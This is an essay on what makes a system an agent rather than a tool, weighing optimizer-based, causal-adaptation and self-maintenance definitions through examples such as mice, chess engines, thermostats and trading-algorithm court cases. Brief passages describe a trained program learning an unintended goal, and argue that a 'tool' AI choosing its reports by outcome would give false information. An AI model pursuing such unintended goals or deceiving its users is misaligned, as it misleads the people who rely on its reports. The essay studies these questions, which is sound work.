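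*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most precise criterion. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer. Its designer was one, because they searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure rather than its behavior, so Shannon's searching machine qualifies but his dictionary doesn't.

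Internal structure matters because it affects what a system does in new conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a program to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. The program might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same in those mazes either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, where it goes would depend on which objective it had learned.

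This definition can be hard to apply. Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. It can be just as hard to tell whether a neural network searches, because training can produce a search that nobody programmed, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network. The definition also covers the algorithms that train neural networks, since they search for parameters that score well. Hubinger and colleagues intend this, but Ngo objects that it groups a procedure that makes small local improvements with a person who plans. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

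In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the definition leaves out an important class of systems. He calls the process that Hubinger and colleagues describe "selection". A selection process can try many options, score each one and output only the best, while a "control" process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile is a control process because it can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns it can make later. A chess program combines the two, because it gets one attempt at each game but chooses its moves by selection.

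Demski discusses a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program, roughly in order of sophistication. The missile is the most awkward case for Hubinger and colleagues. It may have a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives. It would then have a model and an aim but not count as an optimizer. Demski suspects that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before they search, but he doesn't say where.

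A pricing problem shows why search may be too strict a requirement. Suppose a shop's customers buy 100 − bp units of a product at a price of p dollars, where b measures how sensitive they are to price, and the product costs nothing to supply. The shop's revenue is p(100 − bp). One pricing program tries every possible price and picks the best. Another uses the formula p = 50/b, which gives the same answer. When b is 5, both charge $10 and the shop earns $500. If b rises to 10 and both programs receive the new figure, both cut the price to $5 and the shop earns $250, whereas at a fixed price of $10 it would sell nothing.

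Unlike the sign, both programs respond to how price affects revenue, although only one of them searches. A test for agency based on this response can include the formula and exclude the sign without requiring any particular mechanism.

### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues propose a test of this kind. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. They call this counterfactual adaptation because the test depends on what the system would do in conditions that may never arise.

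Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the cheese in two ways. It can move right and find the cheese there, or slip left when the cheese happens to be on the left:

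pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going right therefore succeeds 70 percent of the time and going left 30 percent. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the figures swap, and a mouse that adapts will start to choose left. Changing the ice has the same effect, as the table shows.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
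|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

When both numbers change, the changes cancel out and right is the better choice again. A mouse that goes right out of habit would make the same choice as an adaptable one in the top and bottom rows of the table. We can tell them apart only in the two middle rows, where left is the better choice.

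Kenton and colleagues also use such experiments to work out what the mouse wants. In one, the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. An adaptable mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In another, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of the result, it should stop responding to changes in the location of the cheese too.

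This last check excludes systems that respond to a change for some other reason. A compass needle turns when someone moves a nearby magnet, but it would turn the same way even if its direction affected nothing, so it doesn't turn in order to bring something about.

With enough experiments of this kind, the researchers can build a diagram of which variables are decisions, which are goals and which are neither. They prove that their procedure finds the correct diagram if agents always make the best available choice and don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to change each part of the environment in a way that the agents can respond to. Real mice and people don't meet these conditions perfectly. The procedure can also miscount agents. For example, it treats a person and a robot as one agent if they share exactly the same goal.

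The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticize Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers only what a system actually does and so might count a lucky fit as agency. The rock is a weak example because "it stays where it is" describes it at least as simply as any goal would. The criticism applies better to a complicated system such as Shannon's dictionary, where stating a goal describes the moves far more briefly than listing them.

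### Two noughts-and-crosses players

Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, uses a smaller version of Shannon's contrast. One program plays noughts and crosses by using minimax to find the best move from the rules and the position. The other plays exactly the same way by looking up its move in a table that covers every position. The table is practical because there are at most 19,683 (3^9) ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks.

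Shah then reverses the winning rule, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. Suppose it is the crosses' turn, and they have two squares in the top row, with the third one free. Taking the free square won under the old rule, so this is the move in the table. The program with the table still plays it, even though it now loses. The searching program reads the new rule and avoids that square.

The searching program adapts by Kenton and colleagues' standard, and the table doesn't. The searching program also contains the mechanism that Hubinger and colleagues look for, so the two approaches agree here. A defender of Dennett could agree as well, if the observer can watch games under both rules, because assuming that a player wants to win predicts the searching program's moves under both rules but the table's under only one. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition may be an elaboration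 of Dennett's intentional stance rather than an alternative to it.

To decide whether a system is goal-directed, Shah asks whether a goal predicts how it will behave in new circumstances. He thinks search is unnecessary for goal-directedness, because people pursue goals without a fixed goal in their brains that they use to choose every action. He also thinks search is insufficient, since a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A.

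A reader replied to Shah that making the table may still have involved pursuing a goal. Shah agreed that the moves must have been selected from all the possible ones according to some goal, but pointed out that this goal need not be inside the program. Whoever filled in the table wanted it to win under the original rule, and the table contains only the results of their work.

### An inner process or a wider range of behavior

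Someone could make the table pass Shah's test by adding a second table for the reversed game and a switch that selects between them. The program would then adapt to the new rule without comparing any outcomes. Kenton and colleagues' extra check would catch the simplest version, because the program would still switch tables when the rule changed even if its moves no longer affected who won, much as the compass needle follows the magnet. But the builder could add a table for that case too.

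This suggests that the causal test relies on behavior, as Dennett does, but over a wider range of conditions, and doesn't detect an inner process directly. If so, a large enough collection of tables could pass any one version of the test, and anyone who thinks agency requires actually comparing outcomes would call that result a false positive.

The best reply is that such collections soon become impossible to build. Each independent yes-or-no change to the rules doubles the number of tables, so 10 possible changes require 1,024 tables and 20 require more than a million. A searching program needs only a description of the rules in force. Adlam and colleagues argue that, for this reason, tables are practical only in fairly simple environments. When a table has no entry for a situation, the best available substitute is a similar entry, which fails when conditions interact in unexpected ways.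 A system that succeeds across many unfamiliar conditions must, in effect, represent how each action would turn out.

Mathematical results support part of this reply. Jon Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that a system needs a causal model of its environment to cope with a wide enough range of changes. Adlam and colleagues report that Richens and others proved in 2025 that any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model. That result holds no matter how the system works or how it learned.

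The mouse example shows roughly why behavior can reveal a model. If an experimenter varies the ice and finds that the mouse chooses right when it usually moves as intended and left when it usually slips, the experimenter can infer that the mouse acts as if the cheese is more likely to be on the right. More varied experiments could reveal more of the assumptions about the world built into the mouse's policy.

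But a model in this sense is only information that someone could recover from the system's choices. A huge set of tables listing the right action for every change would contain the same information without comparing anything. The theorems therefore show that broad competence requires knowledge of what actions lead to, but not that the system deliberates with that knowledge. For systems that people can build, broad adaptation is strong evidence of something more compact than a table. Adaptation to one or two changes is weak evidence, because a switch or a simple formula can produce it. The pricing formula, for example, handles any value of b but would fail if customers began to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

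Some researchers add the inner requirement as a separate condition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition, but also requires that an agent be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilizes one. The extra condition excludes the tables, but it brings back the problem of defining what counts as a representation.

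### Telling the system about the change

A system cannot adapt to a change it cannot detect. Shah's searching program passes because it reads the rules before it plays. If its programmer had written the original winning rule into the code, it would still try to complete rows in the reversed game and would lose as badly as the table. People also fail such tests if nobody tells them what has changed.

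Kenton and colleagues therefore require that the system be aware of the change. The experimenter can usually just tell a person about it. The mouse can learn about it through repeated trials, in which the experimenter keeps the new arrangement in place until the mouse's behavior settles. A change in a single trial doesn't count, because the mouse has had no chance to learn from it.

This condition could make the test impossible to fail. Whenever a system doesn't adapt, its defender can say that nobody informed it properly. Someone could "inform" the table by rewriting its entries, but then the person would have done the adapting. A reasonable restriction is to count only information that arrives through the system's normal inputs. This restriction doesn't settle how much help a system may have or how long it may take to adapt.

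The researcher Ryan Carey raised a related objection in a comment on a summary of Kenton and colleagues' work. The test works well once someone has divided a system into individual actions and the policy behind them, but a physical system doesn't come already divided this way. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and he thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

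Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that repeated trials provide a natural way to separate individual events from the policy. Whatever happens within one trial is an individual event, and whatever carries over from trial to trial and can change through learning belongs to the policy. He treats the reflex as the product of an "agentic decision" by evolution, because it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world.

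This answers Carey's question about what a policy is, but it makes the verdict depend on how long the observer waits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, accept that adaptation happens on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt through evolution, through experience, through planning and through learning from others. They also suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. Such measurements are more informative than a yes or no, and people who disagree about what an agent is can still check them. For example, an observer might report that a mouse learned the new location of the cheese within 50 trials.

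### Policies frozen after training

The choice of timescale matters most for systems that stop learning before people use them. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a program in the mouse's position, with the cheese usually on the right. The program learns to choose right and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The developer then freezes the policy, and someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. The program keeps choosing right, and its success rate falls to 30 percent and stays there. If the developer resumes training, the program learns to choose left and its success rate returns to 70 percent.

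Kenton and colleagues conclude that the frozen policy is generally not an agent, but that the training process behind it is. The same reasoning applies to other manufactured devices, including thermostats, whose designers would have built them differently if the world were different. Whether an observer finds adaptation therefore depends on whether they include the process of creation or look only at the finished product.

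The qualifier "in general" matters because a frozen policy can still respond to what it observes. If the program had a camera and had learned to walk toward cheese wherever it saw some, moving the cheese would change its choice without further learning. One could call this a new choice under an old policy, or adaptation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a fixed rule linking inputs to outputs is adaptive depends on which changes in behavior the observer decides to count.

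This choice is hard to avoid with language models. Their parameters normally stay fixed during use, but MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach them some things in the prompt. If a user explains that left and right have been swapped in a game, the model may play differently for the rest of the conversation. Its policy has changed if each move counts as a trial, but not if the whole conversation counts as a single input.

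The two approaches within this view also disagree about a frozen network that searches internally. It is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since freezing the parameters doesn't stop the search. The causal test gives a mixed result, because the network adapts to changes that its inputs reveal and its search can take into account, such as a blocked corridor in a maze, but not to changes it can't observe in the effects of its actions. The general result about frozen policies is therefore too coarse for such a network, and an observer has to say which changes it can adapt to.

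The number of agents the test finds can also depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. In an actor-critic program, a critic estimates how good each action would be and an actor follows those estimates. If an experimenter changes what the actions lead to while holding the critic's estimates fixed, the actor doesn't respond, because it adapts to the critic, which in turn adapts to the world. Kenton and colleagues therefore identify two agents with different goals, but find a single agent when they describe the program in less detail. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defends the simpler description as a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

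Abel and colleagues conclude from such cases that agency is always relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices about the system's boundary, the relevant causes, and what counts as a goal or an adaptation. Kenton and colleagues also say that their results depend on which variables the model includes. But once someone has made those choices, the experimental results don't depend on the observer's opinion. The frozen policy keeps choosing right, and the training process produces a policy that chooses left. These results conflict only if people call something an "agent" without saying which system they mean.

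Everitt says the thermostat and the spinal reflex inherit their agency from what made them. He contrasts them with "proper agents", which can adapt without repeating the process that created them, as humans can when they enter a new environment. He calls these thoughts half-developed. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process in many analyses, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

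## Third view: an agent has purposes of its own, and a tool has its maker's

Everitt suggests that thermostats inherit their agency from whatever made them. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C because a designer built it to hold a temperature and a householder chose the number, so perhaps the purpose belongs only to those two people. On the third view, a system is an agent only if the goal it pursues is its own. An observer can show that a goal predicts a system's behavior, or that the system adapts in pursuit of it, without showing whose goal it is.

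Some holders of this view judge a system by what people made it for. They call a chess program a tool, however clever it is, because people wrote it and run it for their own ends. Others look for goals that arise from a system's own activity, as a bacterium's need for sugar arises from its metabolism.

### Tools that report and agents that act

In 2012, Karnofsky drew the best-known distinction between tools and agents in AI while criticizing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like that route can ignore it or change the settings.

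Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. He thought a program in tool mode had no wants, and so no reason to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky listed the chess engine Rybka among the programs that people can use as tools. Someone who analyzes a finished game with an engine reads its recommended moves and decides what to do with them. In a tournament between computers, the same engine would be in what he called "agent mode". In both cases, the engine searches for a move and sends it to another program, which either shows it to a person or plays it. Karnofsky's distinction therefore applies to the whole arrangement rather than to the engine alone.

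A thermostat matches neither set of instructions, because it acts without human approval but never calculates which action would be best. A trading program that picks orders by expected profit and sends them to the market matches the instructions for an agent. But someone who cared only about whose ends it served would call it a tool, because all the profit goes to its owner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that tools and agents differ much less on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model of the world, a way of planning and a formal statement of what the user wants. A tool also needs a way to choose what to tell the user, and this can give it a goal. If it picks the report that leads to the outcome it scores highest, it will give false information whenever a false report leads to a higher-scoring outcome. If it instead lays out its reasons, the user may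 be unable to follow them. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn, for example, is a search tree with billions of continuations.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described first writing a program that answers a question, then, once the answers are reliable, letting it act on them with as little human input as possible.

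This argument was mainly about safety, and Karnofsky can answer part of it, because a program that prints its scores in a fixed format doesn't choose its words for their effect on the reader. But Yudkowsky's point about internal workings counts against using the distinction between tools and agents to decide which systems have goals. If an engine has a goal during a tournament, it is hard to see how it could lose that goal when a person reads its moves, because the person adds control over the consequences but doesn't change the search.

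### What a system is for and what it aims at

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objectives, meaning what its makers or evolution selected it to do well, from the system's own goals. Insects contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they don't need to understand what a society is. Similarly, a program could trade shares very well without understanding how its trades affect society.

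A system can therefore serve a purpose without having it as a goal, and it can have a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze program whose makers wanted it to reach doors, but which might have learned to look for red things instead. If it had, anyone who used its makers' intentions to predict where it would go in a new maze would be wrong.

Something can also serve someone else's ends while having its own. A farmer may breed, buy and train a sheepdog purely to herd sheep, but the dog still wants to eat. Aristotle called a slave a living tool, yet slaves had purposes that their owners neither gave them nor wanted them to have. To show that a machine is only a tool, a defender of the design-intent test has to show that it has no goals of its own, and people's reasons for making it can't show that.

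A better version of the test is based on what people leave for the machine to decide. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Van Lier calls something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. She objects to the broader definition given by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, under which an earthquake is an agent because it changes its surroundings. In her view, a language model and its user together form a "collaborative agent", in which the model is a dependent part supervised by the user.

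The currency execution algorithms in the BIS survey fit this description well, since the program sets only the timing and size of each small sale. Cases get harder as people hand over more decisions. Van Lier discusses "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on a robotic platform. One could call such a laboratory autonomous, because it does work that only researchers could do before, or highly automated, because its equipment and training limit what it can try, and she leaves the choice open.

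### Trading programs in court

Legal questions about contracts and crimes often depend on what someone knew or intended, so courts have had to decide whose knowledge and intentions count when a program does the trading. B2C2, a market maker, traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform using a program that B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote in 2016. According to Quimbee's case summary, *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he included "deep prices" that would cover B2C2's risks in uncertain markets and make any trade at those prices worthwhile.

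In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. B2C2's program fell back on its deep prices, which the platform automatically accepted on behalf of customers in seven trades. B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 had known about.

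*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), heard in the Singapore International Commercial Court, concerned trades that a program made without any person at B2C2 being aware of them at the time. The judge compared such programs to a kitchen blender, which saves a cook from mixing the ingredients by hand, so he looked for knowledge in the person behind the program. According to the World Law Group (2019), he treated the programmer's state of mind when writing the relevant code as an important factor, and he found Quoine liable.

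Quoine appealed, and the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against it by four judges to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the majority's test. The majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had tried to take advantage of this. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until it made the contracts, and concluded that he had not known of any such mistake. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

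The majority looked to the programmer because, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, programmers set an algorithm's parameters, and the algorithm generally does only what they programmed it to do. The majority limited this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input.

But a chess engine with a fixed network can give the same move every time it receives the same position, and its programmers still can't foresee its moves. Boonen's knowledge could stand in for his program's because he had chosen the deep prices himself, not simply because the program was deterministic. The law article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* blurs this difference by describing deterministic algorithms both as giving the same output for the same input, which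 the engine can do, and as applying preprogrammed rules to reach preset conclusions, which it doesn't do.

Boonen both owned and wrote his program, so we can't tell from his case which role matters. In *United States v. Coscia*, the owner and the programmer were different people. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned a programmer to build two trading programs. When Coscia wanted to sell a few contracts at a good price, a program would place much larger orders to buy. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand, the price rose, and the small sale went through. The program then canceled the large orders, within a fraction of a second. US law calls this spoofing, placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it.

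A crime defined by intent requires someone who had that intent. The plan was Coscia's, so the case did not depend on whether his programs intended anything. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would work like a decoy. The programs were also built to cancel the large orders as soon as another trader began to accept one, which suggested that Coscia never wanted those orders to be filled. A jury convicted him in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

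Both cases fit the view that such programs are tools, but they are weak evidence for it, because a court can decide who should bear a loss or a punishment without deciding whether a program has goals. Employers, for example, are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees are agents.

Regulators also sometimes classify a system by how it works rather than by its purpose. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an "AI system" under the EU's AI Act. Their examples of systems outside the definition include a chess program that uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function. The guidelines exclude it because it applies predefined rules and can assess a position without first learning from data. By this reasoning, the current Stockfish, which has a trained network, probably falls inside the definition while an engine with a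 handwritten evaluation function falls outside it, although people use both for the same purposes.

The Commission drew a distinction much like Ngo's, though it was defining AI systems rather than agents. It treated a system's objectives as internal to the system, and its intended purpose as the use its provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

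### Norms that a system makes for itself

On a stricter version of the third view, agency depends on how a system keeps itself going, not on who made it. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description they hope nobody will dispute. An agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They turn this into three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

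Individuality means that a system creates the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A bacterium does this through chemical reactions that produce the membrane holding them together. With a clock, an observer has to decide which parts belong to it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its environment, the observer would need one too, and so on without end. They conclude that at least some agents must define themselves.

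By their criterion, an individual is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down if separated from the rest. This offers an answer to Abel and colleagues, who think the observer chooses where to draw any agent's boundary. The criterion works well for bacteria but gives no boundary for a thermostat, which is why people can reasonably disagree about whether the heater is part of the thermostat.

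Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider measuring this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence also struggle. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are in almost the same physical situation on the way down. The difference lies in how the fall began, and the researchers express it with three equations:

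dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each affect the other. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's leg muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down. The researchers concede that modelers often have to choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

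Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find sugar. Because the bacterium will fall apart without food, this is a failure for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks. Barandiaran (2025) later argued in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in agents, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria.

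The conditions apply to a particular interaction, so a person can be an agent in general but not with respect to a tremor. The first five rows of the table are Barandiaran and colleagues' examples, and the last three apply their conditions to the machines.

| System | Individuality | Active source | Norms of its own | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
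| Person having Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Only in form | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | Only in form | No | No |
| Learning trader | No | Only in form | No | No |

The thermostat seems to satisfy the third equation, because its switch changes how the heater affects the room. But it is not a self-made individual, so it can't be the source of that change. A cold room also poses no threat to it, but would make the householder, who chose the temperature, uncomfortable.

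A chess engine searches only when another program sends it a command, and it runs equally well after a win or a loss. Its programmers, or the training procedure they chose, determined what counts as a good position. Dou and colleagues' trading algorithm is more active, since it places an order in every round without waiting for a person and changes its own policy as it learns. But Dou and colleagues chose its reward, and Barandiaran and colleagues specifically deny that a system is a model of agency if it only optimizes an externally fixed function.

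These verdicts don't depend on the machines being made of metal and code. Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow that habits or patterns of brain activity could form a self-sustaining network. Suppose a trading program paid for its own servers out of its profits, shut down if it ran out of money, and traded more cautiously as its balance fell. Its trading and computing would sustain each other, so it would come much closer to meeting all three conditions, even if its method of choosing orders were simple. A program that chose orders brilliantly but had a secure budget would still fail. Anyone who thinks this is backwards probably believes that agency has more to do with choosing well than with having something to lose.

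In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to language models. They conclude that a model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and that the error function used to train it is completely external to its operation. They are less definite about whether it is the source of its activity, because a bare model only responds to prompts, but software that lets it write its own plans and use tools brings it somewhat closer to meeting that condition.

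In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) combine the same 2009 definition with Floridi and Sanders's conditions and reach a more generous result. They take normativity to mean that specific goals guide a system's behavior, even if users set those goals, and they conclude that systems based on large models largely qualify. This reading is convenient for comparing products, but it drops the distinctive requirement of the original condition, that the goals be the system's own. A thermostat also has a specific goal in this sense, so the test would have to exclude it on other grounds, such as its inability to learn.

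### Can a given purpose become one's own?

People get many of their purposes from parents, teachers and employers. A woman who became a doctor because her father insisted may now care about medicine more than he ever did. If a purpose that came from someone else can become her own, a programmer's choice of checkmate as an engine's goal doesn't rule out that the goal is now the engine's own.

Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social ones, originate partly outside the individual, who internalizes them, acts on them, and is then affected in some way by success or failure. So their case against the machines has to rest on the claim that success and failure don't matter to the machines, rather than on where the goals came from.

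That claim is plausible for a chess engine after training, because a defeat changes nothing in it, but it is harder to defend for a program that is still learning. When Dou and colleagues' trader earns less than it expected from an order, it lowers the entry for that order in its table and may choose differently next time. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that this affects the program's behavior but not its survival, since the program runs equally well whether the numbers in the table are low or high.

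Goals may not require stakes of that kind. A dying man may work hard to finish a book that won't keep him alive. The best available reply comes from Barandiaran and Almendros, who think that human beings sustain an identity made of habits as well as a body. Their example is their own effort to write a good paper, which is part of being a philosopher. The dying man's book could likewise sustain his identity as a writer. But this makes self-maintenance a much looser requirement. If a network of habits can have norms of its own, defenders of this view need to explain why a policy that a program builds up through its own trading could not.

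### Evolution as a maker

Evolution gave people hunger, fear and affection by selecting for reproduction. If having a maker's purposes makes something a tool, people might be tools too. A reader of Karnofsky's post asked, in the comment *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, whether anything prevents us from reducing an agent to a tool of the forces that created it.

The usual reply is that evolution has no intentions. Some organisms leave more descendants than others, so a person who eats or falls in love is not serving a maker's purposes. Humans therefore still count as agents, but the design-intent test now requires us to know whether a system's maker was an agent before we can classify the system. It also classifies identical systems differently. If an engineer assembled an exact copy of a wild bacterium to clean up oil, the copy would be a tool and the original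 would not, although both would swim toward food for the same reasons.

Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem because their conditions concern how a system is organized now. The engineer's bacterium would maintain itself and would die without food, so it would be an agent whoever made it, even though it would also be useful for cleaning up oil. By the same reasoning, a manufactured machine could be an agent, but it would have to do more than serve its purpose well.

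### When nobody chose the behavior

Boonen could tell the court why he had written a price of 10 bitcoin into his program. The programmer of a trading program that learns chooses only a reward, a list of possible orders and an updating method, and so may have no such explanation for a particular order. When a program arrives at a strategy that nobody designed, its makers' intentions explain why it seeks profit but not why it uses that strategy.

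A defender of design intent can say that this is normal for tools. Someone who asks a navigation program for the fastest route doesn't choose the turns, but the program still serves her purpose. This is a good reply as long as she would accept the route if she saw it. It is much weaker when the program finds a method that its owner never considered and might have forbidden, because the choice of method is then not the owner's, even though the overall purpose still is.

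The judge in the first B2C2 case anticipated this difficulty and, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley, left later courts to settle how to establish knowledge when a computer makes its own decisions. The firm quotes an English judge, Lord Briggs, who was confident that courts used to finding "the governing mind of a corporation" could do the same for robots. But the governing mind of a corporation is one or more human beings. If a court looks for a robot's governing mind in the same way, it will find the person who set the reward, and that person may truthfully say that they did not know about the strategy.

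## Whether a thermostat is a very simple agent or none

An ordinary thermostat never finds a method that would surprise its designer or the householder, so nobody has to look for the governing mind behind it. On the view that agents need purposes of their own, it is a tool. The other two views disagree. If an agent is anything whose behaviour is best predicted by assigning it goals, the thermostat may be an agent of the simplest possible kind, because we can predict when the heater will come on by assuming that it "wants the room at 20 °C". The thermostat seems not to be an agent on the view that agents choose actions by their expected results, because nothing in it represents a result.

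### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather or whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

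McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to a machine. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict it or repair it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, since engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without doing so. He chose the example partly because it is easy to see what the ascription adds when everyone knows how the device works. He also admitted that he wanted to provoke people who thought all such talk was sloppy.

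He set limits on ascribing beliefs to a system. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, come from observation or reasoning, and lead to actions that serve the system's goals. If two sets of beliefs explain the behavior equally well, the smaller set is better, so a stone should be given none. A set that fits a whole family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine. This last rule supports ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, because the same three beliefs fit every design, though the description "feedback controller" fits every design too.

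When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was at fault; a valve had stuck, and hot water kept flowing. Asking about beliefs gave him two places to look, but asking whether one of the sensors was reading low would have given him the same two.

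Saying that a thermostat "thinks" may help people who don't know how it works. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the whole room is cold and overheat the bed. He wrote that most customers didn't need that word, but that it probably helped some of them.

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats must be false. He took it as a starting point for the study of the mind that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he thought that a piece of metal on a wall wasn't even a candidate for having them. He added that if thermostats had minds, nearly everything would, and the theory could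 no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had not ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He considered it useful to ascribe them only where they best express what somebody knows about a system. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. This explanation uses concepts the child already has. McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with a single object, but a number system that started at 2 would be a poor one. In his 1983 article, the thermostat is one and a stone is zero.

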